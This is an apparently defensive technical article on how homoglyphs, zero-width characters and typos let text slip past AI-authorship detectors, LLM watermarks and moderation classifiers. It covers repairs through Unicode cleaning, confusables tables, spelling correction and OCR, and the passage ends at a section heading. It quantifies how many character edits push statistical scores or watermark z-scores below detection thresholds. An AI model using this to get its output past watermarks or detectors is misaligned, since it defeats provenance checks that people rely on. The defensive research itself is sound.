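# Spell-checking and optical character recognition as defences against altered text, and why they often fail

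## What detectors read and how small edits change it

A text detector is a program that labels writing as, for example, AI-generated, toxic, spam or phishing. People can often get text past a detector by changing a few characters, such as dropping a letter or replacing a Latin "a" with the Cyrillic letter that looks the same. Human readers either overlook these changes, called perturbations, or correct them without effort. One defence is to repair the text before it reaches the detector, either by correcting the spelling or by turning the text into an image and reading it back with optical character recognition (OCR), which converts scanned pages into editable text. How well this works depends on what the detector measures and what the edit changed.

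### Disguised words in spam

Disguised text was a problem before language models. Lee and Ng (2005), in *Spam Deobfuscation using a Hidden Markov Model*, listed disguises from real spam, such as "mort gage" for "mortgage" and "v1@gra" for "viagra". Spam filters of the time used the words in a message to estimate how likely it was to be spam, so a word that was new to the filter added very little to the estimate. Hand-written patterns helped only partly. Those from a rule generator that the SpamAssassin filter used missed 6 of 12 examples. Filters retrained on each new disguise were always out of date. Sharma and Lewis, in *Exploiting spammers' tactics of obfuscations for better corporate level spam filtering*, attributed this delay to the endless number of ways to disguise any one word.

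Lee and Ng tried to decode the words instead. Their program looked for the dictionary words most likely to lie behind a string, given how common each word is and how closely each odd character resembles a letter. To judge resemblance, it drew both characters in Arial and compared the pictures, which makes it a distant precursor of OCR repair. On fresh spam it restored 796 of 849 disguised words, or 94%. The pixel comparison raised accuracy only from 93.1% to 93.4%. Their totals also imply that the program got 210 of the 3,956 undisguised words in the same messages wrong, or about 5%.

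Deliberate misspelling has since spread well beyond spam. In their survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, Sperduti and Moreo (2025) describe writers who use it to get hate speech past automatic moderation. They also note that many industrial systems correct spelling first so that later stages can work on clean text. They doubt that this solves the problem, partly because there is often no single correct form to restore, since "labor" and "labour", for example, are both right.

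### From character codes to tokens

A computer stores text as a sequence of numeric codes. The Unicode standard assigns one to every character in the scripts it covers. Latin "a" has the code U+0061 and Cyrillic "а" has U+0430. The two look the same in most typefaces, but a program treats them as different characters, just as it does "a" and "q". Some characters, such as the zero-width space, have a code but no visible shape.

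Language models and most current detectors read text as tokens rather than taking in these codes one at a time. A tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, each a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with its number in that vocabulary. The model uses the number to look up a list of values that represents the token. For *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained fourteen language models that differ only in their tokenisers, with vocabularies ranging from 259 entries to more than 256,000. Most tokenisers work like compressors. Byte-pair encoding, a common method, starts from single symbols and keeps merging the most frequent neighbouring pair until the vocabulary is full. The resulting tokeniser gives common words their own tokens and builds rare words from pieces.

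Misspelled words are rare, so tokenisers often split them into several tokens. GPT-4o's tokeniser has one token for "doctor" but splits the typo "doctro" into "doct" and "ro", while Llama-3.2's splits it into "do", "ct" and "ro". In an example from *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025), one added letter turns "young" into "you" and "neg", two familiar tokens unrelated to youth. The tokens can also be obscure. With a third "s", "assembly" is split into "ass" and "sembly", and *LiteToken* (2026) gives "sembly" as a token so rare that it may confuse some models.

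Some edits can cause errors without splitting a word into several tokens. When Altıntaş and colleagues changed "week" to "weak" in a question about the number of days in a week, six of the fourteen models answered incorrectly, although each word is a single token.

Broken tokens do less harm to a language model's understanding than one might expect. In *Broken Tokens?* (2025), Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct's score on an exam-style test fell only from 77.8 to 74.2 when it received Chinese text split into single characters instead of its usual tokens. When English questions contained homoglyphs (look-alike characters with different codes), the models of Altıntaş and colleagues lost about 11% of their accuracy on average. But a detector's score depends on which tokens appear and how probable they are, and both can change a good deal while the meaning stays clear.

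### Three kinds of detector

To watermark text, a language model's operator makes the model slightly more likely to choose certain tokens as it writes. The watermark test later checks whether those tokens appear more often than they would by chance, so it can recognise only text from models whose operators cooperate. An edit that breaks a favoured token removes one piece of evidence. *Stumbling Blocks*, by Wang, Feng and colleagues (2024), tested twelve attacks against detectors of all three kinds and found the watermark test the most robust. Under character edits and synonym swaps together, it kept 99.9% of its original ability to rank machine text above human text, probably because a few broken tokens among hundreds leave most of the count intact. However, the attackers in that study knew nothing about the detector, and the study covered only one watermarking scheme.

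Statistical tests need no mark. They ask how predictable the text is to a language model, on the reasoning that a machine mostly picks probable tokens and a person does so less consistently. The simplest version averages the logarithm of each token's probability, given the tokens before it:

score = (1/N) × Σ log p(token t | tokens 1 to t−1)

where N is the number of tokens. A score closer to zero means a more predictable text, and so a more machine-like one. Take three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5: the average (in natural logarithms) is −0.77. If a typo splits the middle word into two odd pieces with probabilities 0.001 and 0.01, the average drops to −3.22 and the sentence suddenly looks human. DetectGPT, a more elaborate test of this family, compares a text's probability with that of slightly reworded versions. Wang and colleagues found that typos amounting to some two to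 six character edits could push such tests below random guessing.

The shift does not always favour the attacker. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, ran one test, Fast-DetectGPT, with different language models supplying the probabilities. Homoglyphs in the machine-written texts made detection look much worse with GPT-Neo and much better with GPT-2. Knowing which test is used is therefore not enough to predict how an edit will affect it.

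The third kind is the trained classifier. Developers show a neural network many correctly labelled texts and adjust it until it reproduces the labels. Most toxicity and phishing filters work this way, as do many detectors of AI authorship. The network relies on whatever features of the tokens happened to separate the labels in training, so tokens it rarely saw in training can cause it to misclassify a text. In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) attacked a classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. One well-chosen character edit per review cut its accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%.

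Pruthi and colleagues also found, surprisingly, that classifiers reading characters or word pieces were easier to fool than those reading whole words. A whole-word classifier replaces every word it does not know with the same "unknown" marker, so most misspellings of a word look identical to it. A character-level classifier treats each misspelling as a new input, so an attacker can keep trying until one works. This seems to conflict with the result of Altıntaş and colleagues, whose byte-level model handled misspelled text better than most. The results probably differ because Altıntaş and colleagues used the sort of errors that ordinary writers make, while Pruthi and colleagues searched for the one edit that would fool the classifier.

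### The edits and the repairs aimed at them

Researchers have not agreed on how to classify misspellings. Sperduti and Moreo cite one scheme with three categories and another with fourteen. Six types of edit cover most of the misspellings that matter for detectors.

| Edit | Example | What a reader sees | Repair aimed at it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typo (wrong letter) | "nice" → "nite" | a misspelling | spelling correction |
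| Deletion | "downbeat" → "dwnbeat" | a misspelling | spelling correction |
| Swap | "beautiful" → "beuatiful" | a misspelling, easily missed | spelling correction |
| Inserted space | "mortgage" → "mort gage" | a gap in the word | spelling correction, if the corrector can join words |
| Homoglyph | "paper" → "pаper", with a Cyrillic "а" | usually nothing | Unicode cleaning or OCR round trip |
| Zero-width character | "paper" with an invisible character after "pa" | nothing | Unicode cleaning or OCR round trip |

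People can read jumbled words well as long as the first and last letters stay in place, so Pruthi and colleagues altered only inner letters, and only in words of at least four letters. Homoglyphs and zero-width characters are even easier to read past. They also appear in harmless text, for instance when somebody copies a passage from one system into another, so their presence does not prove an attack.

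Unicode cleaning applies fixed rules that delete invisible (zero-width) characters and use a confusables table to replace each look-alike (homoglyph) with the ordinary character it resembles. An extra rule can reduce repeated spaces between words to one.

Spelling correction replaces a suspect word with the program's best estimate of what the writer intended. It is designed for typos, deletions and swaps, where the damage is visible and the program has to guess the original.

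The OCR round trip renders the text as an image and reads the image back into characters. It is meant to counter homoglyphs and zero-width characters, since the image holds only what a reader would see. Misspellings are visible, so they appear in the image too.

### Measuring misses and false alarms

Most experiments on these defences report one or more of three numbers. Suppose a detector gives each text a score between 0 and 1 and flags everything above 0.55. Four machine-written texts score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. Five human-written texts score 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

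The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that the detector flags. Here it flags one of five, so the rate is 20%, far too high for real use.

The attack success rate is the share of texts that the detector should catch but misses after the attack. Suppose an attacker edits the four machine texts and their scores fall to 0.6, 0.4, 0.35 and 0.15. Only the first is still above 0.55, so the attack success rate is 75%. The detector already missed one of the four before the edits, and a success rate means little without that starting figure. Wang and colleagues instead use "attack success rate" for the share of machine texts the detector still catches, so a high value in their work means the detector is holding up well.

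AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen text that should be flagged scores higher than a randomly chosen text that should not. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs. The machine text scores higher in 17 of them before the attack, an AUROC of 0.85, and in 11 afterwards, an AUROC of 0.55.

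A detector with a good AUROC can still be useless in practice, because a school or a mail provider can tolerate very few false alarms. *WAVEDETECT* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared several detectors on RAID, a large public collection of human and machine text. The trained classifier RADAR had an AUROC of 0.83, and the statistical test Binoculars had 0.84. At a threshold that flags only 0.1% of human texts, Binoculars caught 36% of the machine texts and RADAR caught 0.9%.

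AUROC can also mislead when the experimenter alters only the machine-written texts. Shill and Nandi inserted zero-width characters into machine-written texts, and the AUROC of a simple log-probability test rose from 0.75 to nearly 1, which made the attack appear to help detection. When they put the same characters into the human texts as well, the AUROC fell to 0.58, because the test was detecting the characters regardless of who had written the text. At a threshold that flagged 1% of unaltered human texts, it flagged 98% of the altered human texts.

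A repair can also reduce one error rate without reducing another. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), text with homoglyphs got past a trained AI-text detector in 41% of cases, and mapping the look-alikes back to Latin letters cut that to 2%. But this repair does not address the detector's 76% false positive rate on academic writing, which arose because it misclassified formal prose as machine-written.

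## Decide what must be recovered: the meaning, the word or the exact token

Suppose a writer drops a letter from "colour" and a repair program changes the resulting "colur" to "color". The repair loses nothing for a reader and probably nothing for a toxicity filter, but it may remove a piece of evidence for a watermark test, because "colour" and "color" have different tokens. Judging a repair therefore requires knowing which detector will process its output.

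This mistake is likely because "colour" and "color" are each one edit away from "colur", and the American form is more common. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, compared 1,813 matched pairs of American and British forms. American forms outnumbered British ones in all six pretraining collections they checked, and made up 76% of the matches in 21 public datasets for later training. A corrector that picks the more common candidate will therefore tend to return "color". Nielsen, Kirov and Roark (2023), in *Spelling convention sensitivity in neural language models*, found that texts in training collections mostly, but not always, keep to one convention, so the surrounding text is a helpful but imperfect guide.

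### Three recovery targets

A toxicity classifier needs the words that show a comment is toxic, so the share of all words restored is a poor measure of success. Suppose a comment of 30 words contains one disguised slur. A program that gets the other 29 words right but misses the slur scores 97% and is useless to the classifier. Restoring only the slur would be enough, even with the wrong ending.

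Some filters may work with hardly any repair to the altered text. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, shuffled the letters in nearly every word, and in another test added several times more invisible characters than visible ones. Many language models still performed well. A filter that uses such a model to interpret messages could therefore handle text that would defeat a small classifier.

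A statistical detector averages over the whole text, so it needs most tokens to be right. As an illustration, take a machine-written text of 200 tokens with an average log probability of −2.0, and a test that treats anything above −2.5 as machine-written. Suppose each misspelled word turns one ordinary token into two odd ones with probabilities 0.001 and 0.01, as in the earlier example. Fourteen such words bring the average down to −2.49, and the fifteenth takes it past the threshold. (The sum ignores the effect of a misspelling on the words after it, so the true limit is probably lower.)

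The repair can therefore leave a few errors in place, or pick a wrong word, as long as that word is ordinary and fits the sentence. For example, replacing "colour" with "color" barely changes the average.

A watermark test is much stricter, because it needs the exact tokens that the model wrote. It is harder to say how exactly the text must be recovered for a trained classifier of AI authorship. Nobody has listed the features the classifier relies on, so its developers can find out only by running it on repaired text.

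### How the watermark test counts

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known watermark. Before choosing each token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, then converts the scores into probabilities. The watermarking program applies a hash function, which turns any input into a reproducible but random-looking number, to the previous token and, in the private version, a secret key. The program uses this number to split the vocabulary randomly into a "green list", which holds a share γ of all tokens, and a "red list" with the rest. It then adds a constant δ to the raw score of every green token before the model converts the scores into probabilities.

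Setting δ = 2 multiplies a green token's odds relative to a red one by e², or about 7.4. If two words were equally likely before this bonus and only one is green, the model picks the green one 88% of the time. The bonus has almost no effect when one continuation is almost certain, as "Obama" is after "Barack", so predictable text carries a weak watermark.

The test does not need the language model. Anyone with the tokeniser, the hash function and the key can rebuild each green list and count how many tokens fall on theirs. The score is

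z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

where G is the number of green tokens and T the number of all tokens. Chance alone would give about γT green tokens, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that chance count, so z states how many standard deviations the text lies above chance.

The usual z-score threshold is near 4, which unmarked text should exceed only about 3 times in 100,000. With T = 200 and γ = 0.5, a text needs 129 green tokens to exceed it. In the experiments of Kirchenbauer and colleagues with δ = 2, watermarked texts of this length averaged 159.5 green tokens, a z-score of about 8.4, and 98.4% exceeded the threshold. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that the z-score is an approximation and flags more unmarked text than theory predicts.

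A repair step that joins or splits words can change both T and G in the formula, because *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training* (2026) counts only the tokens left "after any preprocessing".

### One wrong token spoils its neighbours

The key that fixes a token's green list is a hash of h earlier tokens, where h can be more than one. Suppose h = 1, each word is one token, and a repair changes "the harbour wall collapsed" to "the harbor wall collapsed". The test checks whether "harbor" is on the list that follows "the", and it may not be. The test then builds the list for "wall" from "harbor", so that list is wrong too, even though "wall" is intact. "Collapsed" is unaffected because its list depends only on "wall". In general, one wrong token affects h + 1 positions, its own and the h positions whose keys depend on it.

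Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Character-Level Perturbations Disrupt LLM Watermarks*, call the number of positions an edit affects its attack range. They calculate that one homoglyph affects about h + 3 positions, because it typically breaks a token into at least three pieces. In their example, "letter" with a look-alike for one "t" becomes "le", the look-alike and "ter". With h = 1, a replaced word affects two positions and a homoglyph four. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found a larger split, in which "Lighthouse" went from two tokens to nine when Cyrillic characters replaced the "i" and the "s".

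The token at an affected position is still green with probability γ. The two extra pieces dilute the evidence by adding positions that are green only by chance. Suppose a text has 150 green tokens out of 200, with γ = 0.5 and h = 1. Twenty wrong tokens, spaced well apart, would lower the expected z from 7.1 to 5.7. If those twenty words stayed in three pieces each, z would fall to 5.2. Even a repair that guesses the wrong word can therefore help slightly, because it turns the three pieces back into one token.

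In tests, character edits damage watermarks more than word swaps do. Zhang and colleagues tested three of the more robust watermarks by altering a tenth of the tokens in each text at random. Replacing words with synonyms removed the watermark from 7% of the texts on average, and editing characters removed it from 17%.

These figures seem to conflict with those of Wang and colleagues, who found that a watermark test kept 99.9% of its ranking ability under character edits. Much of the difference is probably due to the measure, since a ranking score doesn't depend on the detection threshold. For the green-list watermark on one model, OPT-1.3B, Zhang and colleagues also found an AUROC of 0.999 after the edits, yet 22% of the same kind of texts fell below the fixed threshold.

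A larger h therefore makes exact recovery more important. Designers accept this because, with a small h, the lists are easier to work out from many samples of watermarked text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest an h of 2 or 3 for the simple rule. They also describe a "self-hash" rule, in which a token's status depends on the token itself and one of the h tokens before it. A change to an earlier token then disturbs a given later position with probability 1/h.

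The other extreme, h = 0, uses one fixed green list for the whole text, as the Unigram watermark does. A wrong token then affects only its own score. But *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) points out that the list is the whole secret, and Zhang and colleagues found that its green tokens stand out by their frequency.

### How accurate must a repair be?

A rough calculation turns these counts into a requirement. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from an experiment. Let T = 200, G = 150 and γ = 0.5, so that z = (150 − 100)/√50 = 7.07. Suppose that the repair returns each token intact with probability p. A position keeps its original evidence only if its own token and the h tokens before it are all intact, which happens with probability p^(h+1). Every other position is green with probability γ, as chance would have it, and adds nothing on average to G − γT.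 The expected score is therefore

z after repair ≈ 7.07 × p^(h+1)

OCR errors are usually reported per character, so the probability p that a token survives has to be calculated from the character error rate c. Zhang and colleagues counted 5.18 characters per token in a large collection of web text, which gives p = (1 − c)^5.18.

| Character error rate | Tokens intact | z with h = 0 | z with h = 1 | z with h = 3 |
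|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| 1% | 95% | 6.7 | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| 5% | 77% | 5.4 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| 10% | 58% | 4.1 | 2.4 | 0.8 |

A 5% error rate would only be a nuisance to a human reader, but with h = 1 it lowers the watermark's average score to 4.2, just above the threshold of 4. Individual texts vary around that average by about one unit, so roughly four in ten would fall below the threshold. To keep even the average above it, the character error rate must stay below about 10% for h = 0, 5% for h = 1 and 3% for h = 3.

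Length matters a good deal, because z grows with the square root of T. A text of 800 tokens with the same share of green tokens starts at z = 14.1 and still averages 4.7 at an error rate of 10% with h = 1. A text of 50 tokens starts at 3.5, so it would go undetected even after a perfect repair.

*Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (Yan and Murawaki, 2025) provides a partial check on the formula. They selected 20% or 40% of the tokens at random and had the language model choose them again. With h = 1, the formula predicts that a detection score of 7.58 will fall to 4.9 at 20% and 2.7 at 40%. They measured 4.6 and 2.6. With h = 0, it predicts that a score of 7.76 will fall to 6.2 and 4.7, and they measured 6.4 and 5.2.

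They also tested the self-hash rule with h = 4. Its score fell from 7.33 to 4.1 and 2.0, whereas the simple rule's score should fall to 2.4 and 0.6 with the same h. Self-hashing seems to prevent most of the damage to neighbouring tokens.

The calculation treats errors as independent, but a blurred line or an unfamiliar name can produce several together. Clustered errors do less harm per error. With h = 1, two adjacent wrong tokens affect three positions, while two far apart affect four. Several wrong characters in the same token produce only one wrong token. An attacker does more harm per error by choosing edits that are hard to undo, and Zhang and colleagues found that repair gave little protection against an attacker who expected it.

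The other simplification is that the token count stays the same. A few extra tokens only dilute the score of a yes-or-no watermark, but they can do more harm to a watermark that carries a message, such as an identifier for the user who requested the text. *Look It Up* (2026) describes a message-carrying watermark that worked reasonably well after an attacker deleted a tenth of the words, but inserted words made the program read out a wrong message more often. The paper recommends comparing the result with valid messages by Levenshtein distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions between two sequences.

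### Correct text can still give the wrong tokens

Even a repair that restores every character may not restore every token. A language model can write "nobody" as two tokens, "no" and "body", but a watermark test's tokeniser encodes the finished word as the single token "nobody". Yan and Murawaki found at least one such mismatch in 33.6% of 200-token texts from Llama-2-7b, but the mismatches involved only 0.23% of tokens. They weaken the watermark test only slightly. When the model avoided most mismatches as it wrote, the detection score rose from 7.58 to 7.73.

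A designer could also make the test less demanding. Li (2026), in *Tokenization-Invariant Watermarking*, proposes a watermark that scores bytes, the units in which a computer stores characters, and ignores spaces and invisible characters. A repair then has to recover the characters but not the way a tokeniser originally split them. An edit to one byte affects at most 1 + L positions, where L is the number of earlier bytes that the hash takes in. Li notes that recovering the exact original text is sufficient to preserve detection but not necessary.

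This tolerance can reduce accuracy on unaltered text. Li applied one watermarking rule to different units of text on Qwen3-8B. On unaltered text, scoring by token gave an AUROC of 0.81, against 0.72 for scoring by character. After an attacker with full access to the test altered 5% of the words, the token version fell to 0.21 and the character version fell to 0.49, which is about the level of chance.

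Recovery targets can also conflict, because some watermarks consist of the characters that a repair removes. *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (2026) examines marks that swap letters for homoglyphs or insert invisible characters according to a secret key. Someone can add these marks to a finished text, whoever wrote it. The paper reports that mapping look-alikes to ordinary characters, together with standardising character variants and spaces, erases the marks in every language tested. The same repair may remove evidence that a phishing filter needs, such as a Cyrillic letter in a bank's name, which the bank itself would have little reason to use. An operator who runs several detectors should therefore keep the original text and give each detector the version it needs.

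## Clean the Unicode characters before correcting anything

Suppose somebody writes "cat" with a Cyrillic "а". A spelling corrector treats the result as an unknown word and has to guess among words one letter away, such as "cat", "cot" and "cut". Unicode cleaning restores "cat" without guessing, because it uses a table to replace the Cyrillic letter with the Latin one. An OCR round trip would probably return "cat" too, but it would reread every other word in the text and might get some of them wrong.

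Cleaning should therefore come first. Its rules always give the same output for the same input, and they change only the characters they list. Cleaning is also fast. In *NormDetect*, Cui, Meng and Tang (2026) measured it at 0.8 milliseconds per document, compared with about a third of a second for the detector that then processed the text.

Skipping this step can also cause errors that nobody notices. In one test, *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* replaced 30% of the characters in each text with look-alikes, then used a program to extract the verbs. The program failed outright on only 5% of the texts, but the verbs it returned overlapped just 30% with those in the unaltered versions.

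### Delete, then normalise

The first rule is to delete invisible characters, usually everything in Unicode's "format" category, which includes zero-width spaces, soft hyphens and the marks that set writing direction.

This is safe for most English text but not for every language. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) gives the example of a Persian word that means "a letter" with an invisible character called a zero-width non-joiner and "names of" without it. In Sinhala, deleting a similar character from the name "Sri Lanka" spoils the shape of the first syllable. The Consortium recommends that systems allow these characters in names and other identifiers only where the script needs them. A cleaning step could likewise delete them between Latin letters but leave them in Persian words.

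The next rule is normalisation, which gives equivalent characters the same code. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2025) defines four versions, two of which matter most here.

NFC (Normalization Form C) merges different encodings of the same character. A computer can store "Ç" as one code or as a "C" followed by a separate cedilla, and NFC turns both into the single code. It breaks each character into its parts, puts any accents in a fixed order and rejoins the parts where a single code exists. An invisible character between a letter and its accent can't be left in place if the two are to rejoin, so it is better to delete such characters before applying NFC.

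NFKC (Normalization Form KC) also replaces variants of a character with the ordinary form. The single character "ﬁ" becomes "f" and "i", and the bold mathematical "𝐇" becomes "H", so NFKC undoes disguises that use decorative letters. But it turns "i⁹" into "i9", which can change the meaning of a formula. The Unicode Consortium warns that NFKC "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text". Neither form changes text containing only unaccented Latin letters, digits and basic punctuation.

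NFKC doesn't change Cyrillic "а", because normalisation merges characters only when they represent the same underlying character. The ohm sign becomes the Greek capital omega because it is an omega with a special use. Cyrillic "а" belongs to a different alphabet from the Latin letter and only looks like it. Merging letters by shape would also damage ordinary Russian, where "р" looks like a Latin "p" but stands for an "r" sound.

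### Map the look-alikes

Replacing Cyrillic "а" requires a confusables table, such as the Unicode Consortium's, which has about 6,565 entries. In *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, the software developer paultendo points out that this table is meant to detect deceptive names, such as an "аdmin" account with a Cyrillic "а". A login system can reject such a name, but a text detector can't reject every message that contains an unusual letter, so its designers use the table to rewrite the text instead.

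The order of the steps matters for that use. The old long "ſ" looks like an "f" but is a form of "s". The Unicode table maps it to "f", and NFKC maps it to "s", so applying the table first turns "teſt" into "teft", while applying NFKC first gives "test". The other 30 conflicts involve decorative versions of capital I, zero and one, which the table maps to "l", "o" and "l". Running NFKC first resolves all 31 conflicts. It also makes most of the table unnecessary, and paultendo kept only 613 entries for characters that still resemble a Latin letter or digit after NFKC.

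A much smaller table can be enough for a particular test. Cui and colleagues mapped 37 Cyrillic and Greek letters and seven punctuation marks, then applied NFKC, and deleted the format characters last. Mapping first did no harm because their table contained none of the disputed characters. A longer table would cover more substitutions but can do worse overall, since each entry is another character the program may rewrite in legitimate text.

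The punctuation rules are unsuitable for a watermark test because they replace curly quotation marks with straight ones. If a language model wrote the curly marks, this changes tokens that nobody had altered.

### What cleaning recovers

*Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (October 2026) compared NFKC directly with a confusables table, though the paper is mainly about "humanized" text, which a language model has rewritten to sound more human. Three rounds of such rewriting barely helped machine-written texts get past a detector built on the language model RoBERTa, and it still caught 95% of them. The separate look-alike test used the same detector and English texts from M4, a public collection of human and machine writing. The study drew 10,000 samples from M4, split equally between validation and testing, but the paper doesn't state how many the look-alike test used.

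Replacing 5% of the characters, about 15 per text, let 13% of the machine-written texts through. Replacing 20% raised the attack success rate to the 41% mentioned earlier, and replacing 30% raised it no further. NFKC left the rate at 41%, as expected from its definition, and only the table of common look-alikes reduced it to 2%.

The contrast between NFKC and the table is convincing, but the exact figures are less certain. A separate comparison in the paper gives an attack success rate of 30% at the detector's default threshold and doesn't explain the difference. The 2% also depends on the table containing the characters the attack used, so an attacker who chose other characters would succeed more often.

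Cui and colleagues tested cleaning on Binoculars, a statistical test for machine-written text. Binoculars measures how poorly one language model predicts a text, then divides that by a measure of how far the model's predictions differ from another model's. A low ratio suggests machine writing. Cui and colleagues took 600 machine-written texts from the public RAID collection, in twelve groups of about 50. One group was unaltered, and each of the others had undergone a different attack. They set the threshold to flag 0.1% of human texts.

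| Texts | Caught before cleaning | Caught after cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 75.5% | 75.5% |
| Homoglyphs | 4.2% | 56.3% |
| Zero-width spaces | 2.0% | 62.0% |
| Paraphrased | 45.9% | 45.9% |
| Synonyms swapped | 14.5% | 14.5% |

Cleaning reduced the average length of the homoglyph texts from 489 tokens to 327, because the edits had broken words into extra tokens. It did not change the share caught in the other ten groups, including the misspelled texts, whose typos use ordinary letters that these rules leave unchanged. Binoculars flagged 7 of 7,521 human texts both with and without cleaning, so cleaning added no false alarms.

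Detection of the cleaned texts was still below the 75.5% for unaltered ones. Part of the gap may be due to chance, because each group had only about 50 texts and the texts differed between groups. The small table may also have missed some look-alike characters.

Cleaning cannot make a poor detector accurate. When Cui and colleagues ran Binoculars with two Gemma-4-12B models instead of the usual Falcon-7B pair, it detected 0.7% of all the machine-written texts before cleaning and 1.3% after.

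### Language models as an alternative to a table

A fixed table misses any look-alikes that attackers find after it is made. In *The Lies Characters Tell*, Cooper, Blanco and Surdeanu (2025) found new look-alikes every year from 2009 to 2022 in a collection of offensive tweets. Instead of using a table, they asked language models to repair the text in two ways. In the direct method, they told the model to replace the non-Latin characters with the right Latin letters. In the indirect method, they first replaced every non-Latin character with a blank, then asked the model to fill the blanks from context. Both prompts included a few worked examples.

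To test the repairs, they took disguised spellings of 982 words from real tweets and inserted them into tweets whose original wording they knew. They scored each tweet's similarity to the original before and after repair, with 1 as a perfect match. Before repair, the 28,746 disguised tweets averaged 0.64. GPT-4o-mini raised this to 0.96 with the direct method and 0.91 with the indirect one. A smaller open model, Llama 3.1 8B, reached 0.89 and 0.81.

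The indirect method probably did worse because some words consisted entirely of look-alikes, so the model received only blanks in their place. Its weakness was clearer on 700 real disguised tweets, which people had repaired by hand for comparison. On these tweets, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.89 with the direct method and 0.75 with the indirect one.

Cooper and colleagues then tested four existing hate-speech classifiers on the 700 tweets. They measured performance by F1, which combines the share of hateful tweets caught with the share of flagged tweets that were hateful.

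| Version of the tweets | F1 across the four classifiers |
|---|---|
| Unrepaired | 0.24 to 0.52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, direct | 0.43 to 0.60 |
| GPT-4o-mini, direct | 0.56 to 0.69 |
| Repaired by hand | 0.57 to 0.71 |

GPT-4o-mini's repairs were therefore almost as useful to these classifiers as human repairs. However, the experiment doesn't show that a language model beats a confusables table, because Cooper and colleagues didn't test such a table. They compared their method with NFC, NFKD (a relative of NFKC that leaves accents separate), and two programs that convert letters by sound, Unidecode and cyrtranslit. Converting by sound turns "apple" with a Cyrillic "р" into "aprle", which probably explains why those programs reached only 0.78 and 0.77 on the larger test.

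A language model may also change words that needed no repair. GPT-4o-mini's direct repairs of the real tweets differed from the human versions by an average of 3.44 character edits per tweet. Such changes matter most for a watermark test. One sensible option is to use a table for the characters it covers and a language model only for the rest.

### Clean at detection, but keep altered training examples

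Developers can clean the texts a classifier learns from, the texts it later judges, both, or neither. Mady, Li and colleagues (2026) tested all four options on a detector of AI-written text in *DeBERTa-ConPara*. Their cleaning step replaced look-alike characters and typographic punctuation with plain equivalents, removed accents, deleted format characters and collapsed repeated spaces. Their full training set had about 1.55 million texts from several collections, and they tested the classifier on 672,000 texts from RAID whose labels they never saw.

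The table gives the share of machine-written texts that each version caught at a threshold that flags 1% of human texts.

| Training texts | Texts at detection | Caught among unaltered texts | Caught among all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | Raw | 97.2% | 93.8% |
| Raw | Cleaned | 97.0% | 96.6% |
| Cleaned | Raw | 95.3% | 79.5% |
| Cleaned | Cleaned | 95.4% | 94.5% |

Cleaning text at detection helped whether the classifier had been trained on raw or cleaned text. Nearly all of the gain came on texts with homoglyphs or zero-width spaces. Without cleaning at detection, the classifier trained on cleaned text caught only 11% of texts with homoglyphs and 1% of those with zero-width spaces. With cleaning at detection, the classifier trained on raw text caught 97% of both, the same share as for unaltered text. On two other collections, which contained no such edits, cleaning at detection made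 almost no difference.

Cleaning the training texts removed the examples from which the classifier could have learned to recognise altered writing. RAID contains each text in its original form and in eleven versions altered by attacks. After cleaning, the versions with homoglyphs, zero-width spaces or extra spaces became identical to the original, and the deduplication program removed them. Of 1,892 sampled texts, only 1,223 remained, a loss of 35%.

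The evidence for cleaning texts at detection is stronger than the evidence against cleaning the training texts. Each comparison of raw and cleaned texts at detection used the same trained classifier, so chance differences between training runs cannot explain the gain. The comparison of raw and cleaned training texts used different classifiers, each trained once. With cleaning at detection, the classifier trained on raw texts was only 2 percentage points ahead, while three runs of a single set-up differed by up to 10.7 points. In a second version of the classifier, with extra hand-built features, raw training led by more, 94.7% to 87.5%.

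Keeping the raw examples still seems wise, because they offer some protection when the table misses a character. The classifier trained on raw text caught 86% of texts with homoglyphs and 74% of those with zero-width spaces, even without cleaning at detection.

### Where the rules run out

An attacker can add accents to ordinary letters, and normalizing the text to NFC or NFKC doesn't remove them. Mady and colleagues removed all accents, which does little harm in English, the only language they tested. In French, removing accents turns both "pêcheur" (fisherman) and "pécheur" (sinner) into "pecheur".

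Texts in more than one script are harder to clean. A table that maps Cyrillic letters to Latin ones wherever they occur can turn the Russian word "рост" (growth) into three Latin letters followed by a Cyrillic "т", which is the kind of mixed word that cleaning is supposed to remove. It is safer to apply the table only to words that already mix alphabets.

That rule misses words written entirely in look-alike characters, which made up 172 of the 2,433 disguised spellings that Cooper and colleagues collected from real tweets. For example, the Cyrillic word "сор" means "litter" in Russian and looks identical to the English "cop". You can't tell from the characters alone which word the writer meant, but you usually can from the language of the sentence.

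Some characters have several plausible originals even in plain English. The digit "1" stands for "i" in "th1s", for "l" in "1ove", and for itself in "10 pounds". A table can map each character to only one replacement, so most tables leave ordinary digits alone. Choosing the right original requires knowing which words exist and which one fits the sentence.

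## Correct the spelling: how a corrector picks a word and when it cannot know

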